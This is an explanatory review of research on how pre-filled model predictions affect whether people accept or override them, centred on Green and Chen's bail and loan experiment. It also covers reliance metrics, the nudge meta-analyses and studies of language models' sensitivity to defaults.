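# How default model outputs affect whether people accept or override algorithmic predictions

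## What a default output is and why people keep defaults

Many organisations, including courts, lenders and hospitals, use statistical models to inform decisions that a person still formally makes. Software shows the model's estimate for a case to a judge, loan officer or doctor, who can follow it or not. A default output is a model output that becomes the answer, or counts as the presumed answer, unless the user changes it. Research on default outputs grew out of work on defaults in consumer choice and public policy, such as a pre-selected pension plan or a pre-ticked box on an organ-donor form, and separate work on how people use advice and automated aids.

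Suppose a court officer has to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The form has a row of buttons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A model has estimated the risk at 40%, so the form opens with 40% already selected. The officer can submit the form as is or click another button first. This setting comes from the experiment on bail and loan decisions in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019).

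The designer of this screen could have made several choices differently. The form could have opened blank, with the 40% printed beside the buttons. It could have asked the officer for her own estimate before showing the model's. If the model had produced several candidate answers, the designer would have had to put one of them at the top of a list. The text could have read "release without money bail" instead of "40% risk", proposing an action instead of giving information. Changing the answer could have required more than a click, such as a typed reason or a supervisor's signature. Real software often combines pre-filling, timing, position, wording and the effort of changing the answer, but each can be varied separately, and an experiment that changes two of them at once cannot show which one affected people's answers.

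### The basic terms

A prediction is a model's estimate about a case, such as the 40%. A recommendation is an action proposed based on a prediction, such as release without money bail. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a separate judgment about how much risk of a missed court date is worth tolerating.

An officer overrides the model when her answer differs from its output by any amount. Reliance is how closely her answer follows the output, whatever she thinks of the model. An officer who complains about the software but replaces her own estimate with its number every time relies on it completely. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right.

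If a model gives a defendant a 40% chance of missing court, the estimate isn't proved wrong by the defendant either appearing or missing the date. An error in the estimate only becomes visible over many cases, for instance if 70% of the defendants given a 40% chance missed court.

### Why people keep a default

*Partitioning default effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the three explanations psychologists usually give for why people keep defaults: effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence.

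The simplest explanation is effort, since keeping the default requires no action and changing it takes at least a click. On the risk form, the officer must also work out another number, which probably takes more effort than the click. A person facing a pre-selected option may only check whether it is good enough instead of comparing all the options.

According to the endorsement account, people treat a default as advice because they infer that its designer thinks it is the right option. If so, a default should have less influence when people distrust its source, and *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment with that result. A model's prediction seems an especially strong case of endorsement, because it is presented as a best estimate and the court chose to install the software that produces it.

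Reference dependence is a less obvious reason people keep defaults. People tend to judge options as gains or losses from a starting point, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. If the default becomes the starting point, leaving it means giving something up. Dinner and colleagues produced default effects in three experiments and found that this mechanism can play a major role. Part of their explanation is that a default changes the questions people ask themselves about the options, and therefore their preferences. It is unclear how well this applies to a risk estimate, since the officer does not own the 40% in the way that an employee has a pension plan. Perhaps the closest equivalent is responsibility, because an officer who lowers the defendant's estimate to 20% may feel that she is taking on a risk that was not hers under the default.

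If officers keep the default mainly because changing it takes effort, making the answer on the form easier to change should shrink the default effect. If they keep it mainly because they see it as a recommendation, telling them that the software selected the button at random should nearly eliminate the effect. If they use the default as a reference point, the effect could persist after both changes.

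Anchoring is the influence of the first value or opinion a person sees on their later judgment. Unlike keeping a default, it can affect someone who rejects the default. Suppose the officer would have answered 70% on a blank form, but after seeing 40% she clicks 60%. She has changed the default, and may think poorly of the model, but seeing its prediction has still lowered her answer by ten points. A 40% printed beside a blank form could have the same effect. In data, people keeping the default should produce a cluster of answers at exactly 40%, whereas anchoring should shift the whole distribution towards it. A pre-filled prediction can have both effects at once, in which case clearing the button but leaving the number on the screen would remove only part of its influence.

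### How large default effects are outside AI

The standard estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. It compared opt-out designs, where the option applies unless the person declines it, with opt-in designs, where the person has to ask for it. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, opt-out raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average.

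That is a large effect by the standards of behavioural research, but the results varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and, less certainly, smaller effects on environmental ones. A possible explanation offered in the paper is that people hold their consumer preferences more loosely. If so, a default should sway an officer with no firm view of a defendant more easily than one who has read the file closely.

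The same meta-analysis also tested which of the three accounts explains the spread in effects. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Studies that scored higher on endorsement had larger effects, by 0.32 for each point on a two-point scale. Effects were also larger, by 0.31, in studies where the default looked like the status quo, though this result became marginal under a stricter analysis. Ratings of effort made no detectable difference, but effort may still matter, because it hardly varied across the studies. It varies more in real systems. Chile, for example, replaced a tick-box for declining organ donation with a notarised statement. Researchers also disagree on how to classify defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) classifies them under effort and reports an average effect of d = 0.58 from 14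 observations, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults favouring an action had more influence when people decided quickly. When decisions took longer, the defaults' advantage was trivial or absent. These results come from four experiments and a pooled analysis that added four pilot studies.

Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successful studies and leave out failed ones, could distort the average effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for it and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing. Their correction added eight hypothetical studies and raised the average to 0.80. They also warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

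Later work on nudges in general has been much less reassuring. Nudges change how a choice is presented but not its options or incentives, and defaults are one kind. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects and reported an average of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of selective publication, and the average effect fell to 0.04. For interventions on the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a credible interval from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for that category was almost evenly balanced between some average effect and none. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between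 −0.01 and 0.08.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) found that nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals and 1.4 points in trials by two American government units. The later published version attributes about 70% of that gap to selective publication. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found that correction reduced the average effect of incentives, nudges and similar measures from 0.173 to 0.063.

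None of these corrections isolates defaults, and several of the critics treat them as a special case. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their pessimism. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main comparison and said these tend to have larger effects. But both papers cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so neither adds independent evidence for the 0.68 estimate.

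The meaning of the near-zero averages is also disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a researcher's blog post, points out that 91% of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, so an average near zero implies many negative results that nobody published. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. The post's own method gives an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This seems a fair objection to the claim that nudges do nothing, but it does not establish that any particular average is correct, and the post does not try to.

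So it is reasonable to believe that defaults often change choices, and to treat 0.68 as a loose guide to how much. But that figure comes from comparing opt-out designs with opt-in designs, which have the opposite default. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded studies that compared a default with a forced choice. The risk form calls for a slightly different comparison, between a pre-filled form and a blank one. If opposite defaults have about equally strong effects, the difference between a default and no default would be roughly half of what the meta-analysis measured.

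A default can raise uptake a lot and change the final outcome only a little. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied automatic enrolment in pension plans, the best-known success of defaults. Using data from nine American plans, they estimated that it raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, after accounting for people who change jobs and withdraw their money.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

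When the default is a model's output, people's attitudes towards machines can also affect whether they keep it. Two research traditions describe opposite tendencies. Automation bias means following an automated aid instead of checking other evidence, which can lead people to act on a wrong output or miss a problem the aid failed to flag. The officer who submits 40% without opening the defendant's file shows this bias. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than the person's own judgment. An officer would show it by changing the 40% because a machine produced it and making a less accurate prediction as a result.

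Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even over an inferior human forecaster. Largely because of this paper, many researchers believed for some years that aversion was the normal reaction to algorithms, which is a broader claim than the paper made. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note that participants in the paper's control conditions, who had not seen the algorithm err, chose it more often than they chose a human.

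Logg and colleagues then tested the general claim directly. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), but half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of other people. The measure was influence, or weight of advice:

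influence = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would have finished on 152 with the algorithm and 149 with the human crowd. People also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Other researchers whom the team asked to predict the attraction result expected people to rely more on human advice.

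Even so, a weight of 0.45 means that people moved less than halfway toward a nearly perfect answer, so they can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still give it too little weight. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who make forecasts regularly, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. This matters for court officers and doctors, who are more like these professionals than like the general public.

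More recent evidence fits the view that aversion to algorithms depends on circumstances. In three experiments with 841 participants, Schaap and Bosse (2025, *Beyond algorithm aversion*) had people compare human and algorithmic decision-makers in financial and romantic settings. The options differed in how much control participants kept and how good the results would be. Both features affected which option people accepted, and their relative importance varied with the setting. Participants showed little sign of a general dislike of algorithms.

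### Why a default output can help or harm

A default makes people more likely to accept an output, whether or not it is correct. This could improve decisions where users reject good predictions, as the professionals in the study by Logg and colleagues did, but it could worsen them where users already accept too much. The finding on decision time is worrying because a hurried officer is likely to be both the easiest to sway and the least able to check the file.

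Suppose an officer sees 100 defendants, and the model's estimate is better than hers in 70 of these cases. Pre-filling the form with the model's estimate leads her to keep it in 20 more cases than before. If those 20 are a fair sample of the 100, 14 of her answers improve and 6 get worse. But if she was already keeping the model's estimate in the 70 cases and correcting it in the other 30, all 20 extra acceptances come from the 30, and each replaces a better answer with a worse one. The model's accuracy is the same in both scenarios, and so is the accuracy of the officer's unaided judgment.

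## How experiments measure the effect of a default

To measure the effect of a default, an experiment has to compare two forms that show the same prediction, one with the prediction pre-selected and one with nothing selected. Suppose a court instead replaces a blank risk form with one that has the model's estimate of 40% pre-selected, and the officers' answers move closer to the model's. The pre-selection may have caused the change, but the officers also learned the model's estimate, which the blank form didn't show. An officer who knows little about a defendant has good reason to move towards 40% even if the form displays the number without pre-selecting it.

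### Blank, printed and pre-filled predictions

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to a form with no prediction, a form with the prediction printed beside the buttons, or a form with the prediction pre-filled. Green and Chen used all three in their bail and loan experiment. Suppose that, for defendants whose predicted risk is 40%, participants' average answer is 60% with no prediction, 50% with a printed one and 46% with a pre-filled one. Seeing the prediction lowers the average by ten points, and pre-filling it lowers the average by four more. Without the printed version, researchers would attribute all 14 points to the default.

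Even this comparison does not separate all the possible causes. The ten points could come from anchoring or from a sensible use of new evidence, and the four points could come from effort, implied endorsement or reference dependence. Researchers need to test further variations of the form to tell these causes apart.

The group with no prediction matters more when the question is whether the software improves decisions at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that an organisation without a model may rely on manual rules, such as priority categories for housing vouchers. A laboratory group working unaided is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a judge using her own discretion, but a poor one for a caseworker who would otherwise follow a rulebook.

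### Asking for an answer twice

In the judge-advisor design, a participant (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice and then answers again. The first answer is unaided, so researchers can measure how far each person's answer moved after the advice. Logg and colleagues used this design when they asked people to guess a stranger's weight.

An experiment can isolate the effect of the source of advice by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. The advice was labeled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number, so only the label differed. When each participant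 saw a single label, the algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.108 on easy photographs and by a further 0.036 on hard ones. When each participant saw both labels, the algorithm label raised it by only 0.027 on easy photographs, which could have been chance, and by a further 0.038 on hard ones.

The design is much less suited to measuring defaults because participants record a provisional judgment before they see the advice, which users of a pre-filled form never have to do. A participant may also keep her first answer unless she has a reason to change it, so that answer can act as the default instead of the model's prediction.

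Repeated questions create another difficulty, because earlier advice can affect later "unaided" answers. This happened in the first experiment by Bogert and colleagues. The two groups were equally confident and quick on the first photograph, but over the whole set, people with the algorithm label became more confident in their initial guesses and spent less time on them. A researcher can avoid this problem by taking the baseline from other people who see only blank forms, but then she can estimate only how far people moved on average, not how far any one person did.

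### Wrong and random outputs

A model often makes mistakes on cases that people also find hard. When people accept those mistakes, experimenters can't tell whether they failed to check the output or checked it and missed the error. Some experimenters therefore insert errors at random, so that wrong outputs are no more common in hard cases than in easy ones.

In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice correct and half 100% too high. Participants gave the wrong advice less weight than the correct advice, by about 0.11 when it was labelled as coming from a crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. So people noticed at least some of the errors and penalised the algorithm more for them. But advice that doubles the true number is fairly easy to doubt, and more people might miss smaller errors. Planting many errors can also teach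 participants to distrust an aid that they would have followed at work, and a court could hardly plant errors in the cases of real defendants.

Random defaults isolate the effect of pre-selection well. An experimenter can print the model's 40% on the form, pre-select a button at random and tell participants that the choice is random. The pre-selected button then carries no information about the defendant, so anyone who keeps a random 90% is probably avoiding effort or not paying attention. However, real software rarely works like this, and participants may stop taking such a strange form seriously.

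### Swapped orders and score cut-offs

The top item in a list of model outputs is usually the one the model rates highest. People may choose it because it is better or because it is at the top. Swapping the order at random puts the same output first for some participants and second for others, which separates the effect of its position from that of its quality. But if participants believe the list runs from best to worst, the swap also changes which output they think the model rates highest. Telling half of them that the order is random would show how much that belief matters.

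Outside the laboratory, researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a default by using a rule that changes it at a particular score. Suppose a court's software proposes release for risks below 50% and money bail for risks of 50% or more. Defendants at 49% and 51% are nearly alike, so a sharp drop in releases between them probably comes from the change of default. Kentucky's bail rules contain such a cut-off.

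Comparing defendants just above and below a cut-off has the advantage of using real decisions by professionals. But the comparison fails if staff can adjust a score to put a defendant on the side they prefer, or if something else changes at the same point. If the label also switches from "moderate" to "high" at 50%, the difference in decisions reflects the combined effect of the label and the default. The result also applies only to defendants near the cut-off, and judges may have firmer views about someone with a score of 5% or 95%.

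Comparing decisions before and after a court installs the software gives even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues note that courts often introduce risk assessments alongside other reforms, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the match rate:

match rate = cases where the final answer equals the model's output / all cases

This counts agreement that would have happened anyway. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, avoid the problem by defining responsiveness, J, as the probability that a judge follows the recommendation when her own decision would have been different. If a is the share of cases in which she would have agreed unaided, their model implies:

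match rate = a + (1 − a) × J

A judge who would have agreed with the model anyway in 60% of cases, and gives way in a quarter of the rest, has a match rate of 70%. She overrules the model in three out of four disagreements, but someone who saw only the match rate might conclude that she usually defers to it.

For answers on a scale, researchers can use the influence measure from the weight-guessing experiment, written here in symbols:

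I = (p − b) / (r − b)

Here p is the final answer, b is the unaided answer and r is the model's output. If an officer would have answered 20% unaided, but sees a model output of 40% and submits 35%, she has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points between her unaided answer and the model's output, so her influence score is 0.75.

Researchers usually drop cases where r is close to b, because dividing by a small number can produce extreme values. If the officer's unaided answer was 39%, the output was 40% and she submits 45% after rereading the file, the formula gives 6, even though the model may not have influenced her change. If r equals b, the formula is undefined. Dropping these cases is sensible, but the average then describes only cases in which the person and the model disagreed.

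An average influence of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the default, or that half the participants kept it exactly and the others ignored it. A study of defaults should therefore report the spread of answers and the match rate along with the average.

Neither measure shows whether the answers were any good. For predictions of a yes-or-no event, a common score is:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

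The experiment scores each officer's prediction as one minus the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the defendant misses court and 0 if he appears. A prediction of 40% scores 0.84 if he appears and 0.64 if he does not, while a prediction of 20% scores 0.96 if he appears and 0.36 if he does not. If 40% of such defendants miss court, predicting 40% scores 0.76 on average and predicting 20% scores 0.72. Officers therefore maximize their expected score by giving their honest estimate.

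Gain expresses the improvement in score relative to what the model could have offered:

gain = (score with the model − score without it) / (model's own score − score without it)

If officers score 0.70 unaided and 0.74 with the model, and the model alone scores 0.78, the gain is 0.5 because the officers achieved half of the available improvement. A gain above 1 would mean that people and the model together did better than the model alone. Like influence, gain becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the model is barely better than the people using it.

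An accurate model can produce no gain if nobody follows it. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which some caseworkers received a tool for choosing employment programmes for jobseekers but largely ignored its recommendations.

### Why acceptance does not measure good reliance

Accepting more of a model's outputs doesn't necessarily make people's decisions more accurate, because accuracy also depends on which outputs they override. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. An officer who accepts every output also gets 80 right. A second officer overrides 10 of the wrong outputs and 20 of the right ones, so he gets 70 right. A third officer who also overrides 30 outputs, but chooses all 20 wrong ones and 10 right ones, gets 90 right.

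| Officer | Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | Right outputs overridden (of 80) | Match rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80 |
| Overrides poorly | 10 | 20 | 70% | 70 |
| Overrides well | 20 | 10 | 70% | 90 |

The two officers who override have the same match rate, but their results differ by 20 cases because they override different outputs. The weaker officer accepts half of the wrong outputs and rejects a quarter of the right ones. The stronger officer accepts none of the wrong outputs and rejects an eighth of the right ones. A default that raises acceptance will tend to reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so a study needs to report the two separately.

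The calculation is more complicated when there are more than two possible answers, because an officer can correctly reject a wrong output and replace it with another wrong answer. Counting correct answers also treats all errors as equally bad, even though jailing someone who would have come to court and releasing someone who then disappears cause different harms.

### How an experiment changes responsiveness

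People's willingness to follow a model may depend on the experiment itself. Raji and Liu examine a trial that Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw a risk assessment only in even-numbered cases. The usual analysis of such a trial assumes that showing an assessment in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another.

Raji and Liu suggest that a judge's response to an algorithm's assessment may depend on her other cases. If she sees assessments in only some cases, she may ignore them to treat all defendants consistently. If the tool keeps reporting "high risk", she may be unable to act on every warning and start responding less. She may also lose trust in the tool if she learns of its mistakes, though in bail cases she often has to decide the next case before she learns the outcome of the last one.

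In their model, a trial can underestimate a tool's effect if a judge responds more to recommendations when more of her cases come with an assessment. Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the use of money bail by 30 percentage points, and that the judge's responsiveness is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of her cases with an assessment. In a trial that covers half her cases, her responsiveness is 0.4 and the measured effect is 12 points. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, her responsiveness rises to 0.6 and the effect to 18 points, so the trial has underestimated it by a third.

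Suppose instead that the judge responds less to warnings as she sees more of them. Her responsiveness is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of her cases in which she sees "high risk", and the model gives that label to half of all defendants. During the trial she sees the label in a quarter of her cases, so her responsiveness is again 0.4 and the measured effect is again 12 points. Under full adoption, the effect would fall to 9 points. The same trial result could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of full adoption, depending on how the judge reacts to seeing more of the tool.

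As a remedy, Raji and Liu favour assigning each judge to a single condition, so that some judges see the assessment in every case and others never do. This requires many judges, because with only a few, differences in leniency between judges could obscure the effect of the tool.

Raji and Liu also ran simulations on the Dane County data. Changing which simulated judges saw the assessment altered the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Labelling more defendants high risk reduced the measured effect. Raji and Liu assumed how the judges would behave, so these results show what could go wrong in a trial, not how real judges react. Imai and colleagues had tested for carry-over between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of cases but kept the share with assessments fixed, so it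 could not have detected an effect of that share. This seems a fair criticism, but it doesn't establish that the effect exists. They also acknowledge mixed evidence on capacity, since some studies find that overloaded people rely on algorithms more.

In the photograph experiment, people who received algorithmic advice spent less time on later questions, which is some direct evidence of carry-over. This suggests that participants in a study of defaults may treat a pre-filled form differently if they get one in every case rather than in every second case.

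### Can language models replace human participants?

Judges and doctors are expensive to recruit, so some researchers would like to experiment instead on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In the most ambitious version, called a digital twin, a language model receives one person's answers to a long questionnaire and predicts how that person would answer new questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people, provided some support for this approach. The twins reproduced six of ten experimental effects found in the people, including anchoring in estimates of the height of the tallest redwood tree.

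Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of twin on defaults in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* and found that the twins matched people poorly. They gave 600 people and their twins two choices, one about a green energy supplier and one about organ donation, and randomly varied the default. People were clearly more likely to choose green energy when it was the default, but the default had no statistically significant effect on the twins. For organ donation, the default had no detectable effect on people but a large effect on the twins. When donation was the default, 61% of people and 88% of twins chose to be donors.

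A possible explanation is that the organ donation task used the exact wording of a famous experiment, and the language model's training data may have included both that wording and the published result. The twins' answers would then reproduce the published result instead of predicting what these 600 people would do. Across all 19 studies in the project, the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20.

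Language models that aren't imitating anyone in particular tend to follow defaults more than people do. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, used a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and can pay to look inside. People chose the default basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it as the default and 88% of the time when the game offered it as one. With the offer, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time. Two other models chose it 89% to 91% of the time, close to the human figure, but one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, declined the default whenever the game first offered it, then often picked the same basket later. Showing the models examples of human play made some of them search for information more as people do, but did not eliminate their sensitivity to nudges.

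Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar tendency. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as 3,600 simulated shoppers in an online grocery shop. Each shopper made six choices between two products. Each product was pre-selected for half of the shoppers, so that any preference for one product cancelled out. The agents chose a given product about 50% of the time when there was no default and 92% of the time when it was pre-selected, or 86% when the models reasoned at length first. They responded more strongly to the default than the people in the experiment on which the shop was modelled. The effect varied widely between models. Extended reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, about the rate expected by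 chance.

It would be convenient if researchers could scale the models' responses down to human size. But the twins in the study by Peng and colleagues reacted too little in one task and too much in the other, so no single correction would work for both. Small changes of wording can matter even more than the choice of model. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play a game in which four players take tokens from a shared resource. They measured:

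net pull = probability of the default value when pre-filled − probability of that value with no default

Net pull averaged 0.53 across models and default values when the prompt called the value pre-selected and said the player could change it. It fell to 0.42 when the prompt invited the player to select whatever number it preferred. With a default of 18 tokens, this rewording cut Llama 3.3's probability of choosing 18 from 0.99 to zero.

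The comparison has the flaw described at the start of this section, because the prompt with no default shows no number. Net pull therefore combines the effect of mentioning 18 with the effect of pre-selecting it, and the experiment cannot separate the two, even for the language models.

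## Predictions, labels and drafts filled in before the user answers

Green and Chen tested the pre-filled risk form in March 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. To isolate the effect of pre-filling, they compared this form with one that printed the same prediction beside blank buttons.

### The bail and loan experiment

Green and Chen built one model for each setting. They trained the bail model on the records of 47,141 defendants whom American courts had released before trial. About 30% of them broke the terms of their release by missing court or being arrested again, and the model estimated the chance that a defendant would do either. They trained the loan model on 206,913 loans that the company Lending Club issued in 2015, and it estimated the chance that a borrower would fail to repay.

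Both models were only moderately accurate. Given one random defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, the bail model gives the first a higher risk about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The equivalent figure for the loan model is 71%. The models were meant to resemble those in use, and the bail model is about as accurate as several that American courts have adopted.

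The experiment had 1,156 participants in the bail setting and 732 in the loan setting, not counting people who failed attention or comprehension checks. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk in steps of 10%. They earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2, depending on their accuracy. Participants in the loan setting saw the same seven facts about each loan that the model used. Those in the bail setting saw the five facts about each defendant that the model used, plus race and gender, which the model did not use but a judge would normally see.

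The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. "RA" in the name of the second stands for risk assessment.

| Condition | What participants saw | Participants (bail / loans) | Average score, bail | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 191 / 112 | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| RA Prediction | The profile and the printed prediction | 200 / 124 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
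| Default | The same, with the prediction pre-filled | 195 / 129 | – | – |
| Update | The profile only, then the printed prediction and a chance to answer again | 186 / 131 | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Explanation | The printed prediction and the facts that raised or lowered it | 174 / 123 | – | – |
| Feedback | The printed prediction, and the real outcome after each answer | 210 / 113 | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

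The paper gives no average score for Default or Explanation and shows their gains only as points on a chart. It reports that in the bail setting both scored significantly better than Baseline and significantly worse than the model alone. It also reports a similar pattern in the loan results.

Seeing the model's prediction therefore helped, but pre-filling it had no detected effect on accuracy. Apart from Baseline, only Update and Feedback differed significantly from RA Prediction in average score. In both settings, Update scored higher and Feedback scored lower.

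### Why similar scores do not mean similar acceptance

Participants may still have accepted the pre-filled prediction more often than the printed one. Accuracy is only an indirect sign of acceptance, and Green and Chen do not report a match rate or an influence figure for Default alone.

The results suggest that pre-filling did not cause a very large increase in how often people accepted the model's predictions. The model scored higher than the participants in every condition, and across the conditions, the more often participants matched the model, the higher their average score (p = 0.012 for bail and 0.055 for loans). If pre-filling had led people to accept nearly every prediction, their scores would have come close to the model's.

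The experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in how often participants matched the model. Suppose participants who saw the printed bail prediction matched it in 40% of cases. If those cases were typical, participants scored 0.803 on them, as the model did, and must have averaged about 0.755 on the rest to reach 0.774 overall. If pre-filling then led them to match the model in another 10% of all cases, drawn at random from the rest, their average score would rise by about 0.005, to 0.779. The experiment only just detected the 0.008 difference between Update and RA Prediction, so it would probably have missed a rise of 0.005.

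The scoring rule also makes small changes in answers hard to detect, because the expected loss grows with the square of the distance from the true rate. If 40% of a group of defendants break the terms of release, answering 50% for everyone adds 0.01 to the average loss compared with answering 40%, and answering 60% adds 0.04. A pre-filled button that moved many answers from 50% to 40% would therefore barely change the score, even though it would change the match rate a great deal.

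Pre-filling may have added little in this experiment because participants already had their own ways of using the model's prediction. In the exit survey, some said they started from the prediction and adjusted it after reading the profile. These participants would already treat a printed 40% as the presumed answer, so pre-selecting it would only save them a click. Others said they formed their own view first or ignored the model, and a pre-selected answer might not have changed that.

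### Answering first and learning the outcome

Participants scored highest in the Update condition, where they answered first and then saw the prediction. In the bail setting, they averaged 0.782, against 0.774 for RA Prediction (p = 0.041), and achieved 60% of the improvement available from the model, against 46%. In the loan setting, they achieved 82% of the available improvement, against 68% (p = 0.019 for the difference in scores). The differences in scores are small, at 0.03 standard deviations of individual prediction scores for bail and 0.05 for loans. Because the study compared several conditions in each setting, neither p-value is strong evidence alone, but the agreement between the two settings helps.

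About two thirds of the improvement over Baseline in the bail setting, and three quarters in the loan setting, was already present in participants' first answers, before they saw the prediction for the case. For bail, those first answers averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for the Baseline group, which had the same profile to work from. Seeing the prediction then raised the average to 0.782.

Green and Chen attribute this to training. Participants saw the model's prediction after each of their own answers, so they could learn how risky such cases usually are. Their initial answers improved over the 40 cases in the bail setting, and improved sharply after the first case in the loan setting. The experiment can't rule out another explanation, that people think harder about an answer when they know they will soon compare it with a model's.

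Learning the real outcomes had the opposite effect. In the bail setting, the Feedback group matched the model on 42.9% of first cases but on only 26.4% of later ones. After seeing whether one defendant had broken the terms of release, many participants started to answer as if they had to predict a yes or no instead of a probability. They chose 0% risk 1.8 times as often as before in the bail setting and 2.8 times as often in the loan setting. Their average scores fell because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

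### Reliance on good and bad predictions

People who use a model well should follow it more closely where it is more accurate. Green and Chen tested whether participants did this by comparing the model's influence on each answer with the score its prediction earned. In the Default condition, they found no relationship for either loans or bail. In the RA Prediction condition, they found no relationship for loans, and for bail participants followed the model slightly less where it scored well. Only the Explanation condition showed the desired pattern, and only for loans; for bail it showed the reverse.

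Participants also judged their own performance and the model's poorly afterward. In the loan setting, people in the Default condition who felt more confident in their answers tended to score lower, and those who saw the model do worse tended to rate it as more accurate. In the bail setting, neither their confidence nor their ratings of the model were significantly related to performance.

These findings suggest that people will not reliably catch a model's errors just because they have the final say, but the test was hard. Each prediction was scored on whether that defendant complied, which participants could not know in advance, and they had almost no information that the model lacked. A court officer who has met the defendant, or knows that he has just moved to another state, has better grounds for an override than the participants did.

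### Differences by race

In the bail setting, participants responded to the model differently depending on the defendant's race. When the model's prediction was higher than the average unaided answer, its influence in RA Prediction was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. For example, if the average unaided answer were 30% for both a Black and a white defendant and the model predicted 50% for both, the average answer would rise to 40% for the Black defendant and about 32% for the white one.

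This gap of 0.38 was equally large in Feedback but fell to 0.07 in Update. In Default, the gap was in the same direction but not statistically significant, which is weak evidence that pre-filling removed it. Default did show a significant disparity on the second measure, the distance between participants' answers and the model's predictions. People who started from a pre-filled prediction still tended to raise it for Black defendants and lower it for white ones.

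On that second measure, the gap between the races was 2.3 percentage points in RA Prediction, 4.1 in Feedback and 0.6 in Update. The second measure is fairer for judging Update because influence in Update starts from each participant's own first answer, which leaves out any racial bias already in that answer. In the other conditions, influence starts from the Baseline group's average answer. Update had the smallest gap on both measures.

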